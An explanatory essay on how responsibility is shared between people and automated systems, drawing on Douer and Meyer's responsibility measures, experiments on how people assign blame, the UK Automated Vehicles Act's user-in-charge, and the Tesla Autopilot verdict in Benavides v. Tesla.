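The number measures how much the nurse influenced the action taken. It doesn't measure the quality of the nurse's judgment, so a nurse who vetoed 40 cuts by rolling a die would get the same 23% as one who had examined each patient. It also doesn't measure responsibility for harm. If one of the four vetoes killed a patient, nobody would say the nurse was only 4% responsible for that death.

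The measure is most useful for showing that a level of automation is a poor guide to influence. Douer and Meyer applied it to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while an operator with independent information makes the final decision. They assumed the operator is rational and knows how good the machine is. When the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the operator to the difference between targets and non-targets, her share of the responsibility fell below 20%. When it was more than three times as sensitive, her share was close to zero, because she would nearly always do best to follow it. When it was less than a third as sensitive, she was almost fully responsible.

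Her share of the responsibility also rose if she and the designers valued the outcomes very differently. With a machine three times as sensitive as she was, her share went from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, because she could no longer assume that the machine's recommendations served her priorities.

In Douer and Meyer's analysis, the operator's share of responsibility was the same whether the weapon waited for her approval (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) or fired unless she objected (level 6). Within a single level, her share could range from almost nothing to almost everything. But Douer and Meyer ignore time, which is the main practical difference between the two levels. An operator with one second to object has much less influence at level 6 than at level 5, where the weapon does not fire until she agrees.

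### When people take a larger share than they should

People don't always use a machine as well as the model assumes. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested this with 60 students who played factory inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a batch of intact items or a batch of defective ones, which were longer on average. A red or green square showed the output of a classification system.

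The lengths of the two batches overlapped a lot for half the students, which made the task hard, and less for the other half. Every student worked with two systems, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87% correctly. They had 50 practice trials with each system before the 50 that counted.

| Student's ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
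| Low | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Better | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| High | Better | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the shares fairly well except when students with a hard task used the better system. They should have left nearly everything to it, but their own choices accounted for almost half of the result. This made them less accurate than if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the coloured square.

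So a regulator shouldn't simply demand a larger human share. A rule requiring people to contribute at least 40% would have allowed the one arrangement in which they clearly interfered too much. The task was artificial and the students had no special skill, but professionals who overrule a better machine could have the same problem.

### Judging a single crash

The formula needs many repetitions of an event, but a court usually has only one. The same researchers, Douer and Meyer (2023), explain in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that nobody can calculate entropy from a single outcome. If the machine alone decided on and carried out the action, as in the swerve at the barrier, they set the person's contribution to zero. For actions that a person chose, they offer two other measures.

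One measure concerns information. Let *b* be the probabilities a rational person would assign to the possible situations using everything she knew, *s* those she would assign using only the system's information, and *h* those she would assign using only her own observations. If *D* is a standard distance between sets of probabilities, her share is *D*(*b*, *s*) / [*D*(*b*, *s*) + *D*(*b*, *h*)]. A driver who can see nothing in thick fog and relies on the car's radar has a share of zero, because *b* and *s* are the same.

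The other measure is how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. It equals *e* raised to the power of the expected value of her action minus that of the best option. Suppose a car sounds a collision warning and the driver carries on. If the expected value of carrying on is 2 units lower than that of braking, the action scores 0.14 out of 1. If most such warnings have been false, the difference might be only 0.2 units, and the score is 0.82. However, an investigator who used units a tenth of the size would express that same difference as 2 and get a score of 0.14 again, so someone has to justify the scale before the score means anything.

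A driver who looks away also poses a problem for this measure. Since she doesn't know about the obstacle, driving on may seem reasonable. Her mistake was to look away, so an investigator would have to score that decision instead.

A different approach compares what someone did with what she could have done. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses a causal model to define blameworthiness relative to an alternative action, and takes into account what each party could know. Suppose the chance of hitting the barrier was 99% with the driver reading a message and 97% with her watching the road. Reading added only 2 percentage points to the risk. With five seconds' warning, it might have added 60, even though her role and the car's level of automation would be the same.

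### Whom people blame

Juries and the public don't calculate any of these numbers. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published experiments in which people read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver wrongly intervened. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene.

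Awad and colleagues found that when only one driver made a mistake, participants put more blame on that driver, whether human or machine. But when a person and a machine shared the driving and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. A typical Level 2 crash fits this second case, since the car makes an error and the driver fails to correct it. The researchers concluded that leaving safety standards to juries might put too little pressure on manufacturers.

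The stories presented the missed intervention as a mistake, but the driver at the barrier didn't make one. A 2022 study by Niek Beckers and colleagues comes closer to her situation. They asked people about crashes in partially automated cars and about the driver's ability to avoid them. Participants recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to respond, but still blamed the driver most. If jurors reason the same way, expert evidence about takeover times may change what they believe about the driver without changing their verdict much.

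However, Peng Liu and Yong Du found in 2022 that participants judged a crash caused by the automation more harshly than one caused by the human driver. This is compatible with Awad's results if people put most of the blame on a machine when it alone is at fault, but blame it less when a person can share the blame. All three studies used short descriptions of invented crashes, and a jury that spends weeks on the evidence may decide differently.

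### The British user-in-charge

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the car or the road so they can intervene immediately. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is then responsible to the regulator for how the car drives.

While such a feature is driving, a person sitting where she could take the controls is the "user-in-charge". She can't be convicted of an offence arising from how the car drives, such as speeding, but she keeps a driver's other duties, including insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. Heikoop and Hagenzieker had noted in 2018 that such duties, including those after an accident, would remain with a person at Level 3.

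Her immunity can end if the car signals her to take over and she doesn't do so within the time allowed. She must have enough time to prepare, and the car must be able to deal safely with her failing to respond. A company therefore can't get a car authorised by relying on her to prevent a crash at a second's notice.

The Act doesn't use SAE levels. A Level 2 feature fails the test because it needs someone to supervise it. A Level 3 feature might pass or fail, depending on how well it handles a request to take over that nobody answers.

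The driver at the barrier gets no immunity, since her car isn't legally self-driving. She probably wouldn't be guilty of careless driving, because a careful driver couldn't have done better. But anyone she injured might be worse off than someone injured by a self-driving car. A 2018 law makes the insurer pay when an authorised car causes an accident while driving itself. After a crash in a supervised car with a blameless driver, the victim may have to prove that the product was defective, so the gap in legal responsibility here is wider at the lower level of automation.

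In 2025, the government said it aimed to have the whole system in place in the second half of 2027, so courts have had no chance to test these rules.

### The Tesla verdict

American courts have had to divide responsibility after crashes. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

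In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation follows Tesla's share of the fault, while the punitive damages are a judgment on its conduct, so a company can owe most of the money for a crash even when it bears a minority of the responsibility.

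The jury had to decide whether the car was defective, whether Tesla had given adequate warnings, and how much each party had contributed. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, but the level didn't determine the split. If the jury had gone by the driver's role alone, McGee would have been 100% responsible, because watching the road was his job. The level may also have changed, since Tesla said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

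McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone because he had stopped looking at the road and the jury still gave Tesla part of the blame. The verdict doesn't refute Awad and colleagues, though, because nobody knows how much blame the same jury would have given Tesla if McGee had been paying attention.

In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

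In July, business groups asked the appeals court to vacate the verdict against Tesla. They object to imposing a duty on manufacturers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. With Tesla's compensatory damages at $42.6 million, that limit would be about $128 million.

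The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). By 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the collision (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The jury split responsibility, which shows that recklessness and a defect can both be causes. If Tesla wins, its share of legal responsibility could fall from a third to zero, even though the facts of the crash and the car's level of automation would be the same.

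### Whether the levels contribute to crashes

In their 2020 article *Unsafe At Any Level*, Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga argue that SAE's levels, adopted by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, contribute to crashes that manufacturers then blame on drivers. Their first example is the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in 2018. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if he wasn't paying attention.

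Canellas and Haga base their argument on foreseeability. They explain that a designer can be liable if scientists already knew that a precaution the designer didn't take was systematically related to that kind of accident. Warnings that people are poor monitors go back to the Fitts report, yet Level 2 requires the driver to supervise the car, judge when to switch the system off and take over at once. Crashes like Huang's were therefore foreseeable, and drivers weren't the only ones to blame.

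They compare the driver to someone on a two-person team whose partner has all the instructions. She knows only that her partner may stop at any moment without notice, that she must then finish the job immediately, and that any failure will be entirely her fault.

This is a good argument that manufacturers should share the blame for badly designed Level 2 cars. The NTSB's investigation of Huang's crash supports sharing it, since it found that Autopilot had steered towards the barrier and that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. But the argument doesn't show that the levels caused any crash. Canellas and Haga count six deaths in automated vehicles by the time of their paper, five of them in Teslas at Level 2, but they don't compare that count with how far people drove such cars, or with deaths in similar cars sold without a level. A car that steers itself and needs constant supervision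 would be just as hard to supervise if SAE had never assigned it a level.

The levels could still contribute indirectly if regulators accept Level 2 cars because the level has an official definition. Canellas and Haga note that many US states allowed Level 2 cars without formal regulation. To show that the definition made the difference, someone would need evidence that regulators or manufacturers would have acted differently without it.

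### Roles that manufacturers assign

Defenders can answer that critics fault levels for failing at something they were never meant to do. SAE calls its levels technical rather than legal, and Canellas and Haga themselves quote Sheridan's statement that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". Kaber pointed out in 2019 that SAE's levels don't address safety. On this view, blaming a driver because her car was at Level 2 is the same kind of mistake as blaming a nurse for a death because she was on duty. In both cases, an investigator can start from the person's role but still has to find out what she could have done.

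That defence of the vocabulary is fair. Courts can use the vocabulary to establish what each party was supposed to do, and then use other tests to decide who pays.

The defence is weaker on the question of who assigns the role. Manufacturers assign SAE levels themselves, so a company that calls its system Level 2 also declares that its customer will watch the road and correct the system's errors. The company has a financial interest in that arrangement and decides how much warning the customer will get. British law requires a regulator to approve a self-driving car before responsibility moves from the driver to the company, but a manufacturer can leave the role with the driver by never applying for approval.
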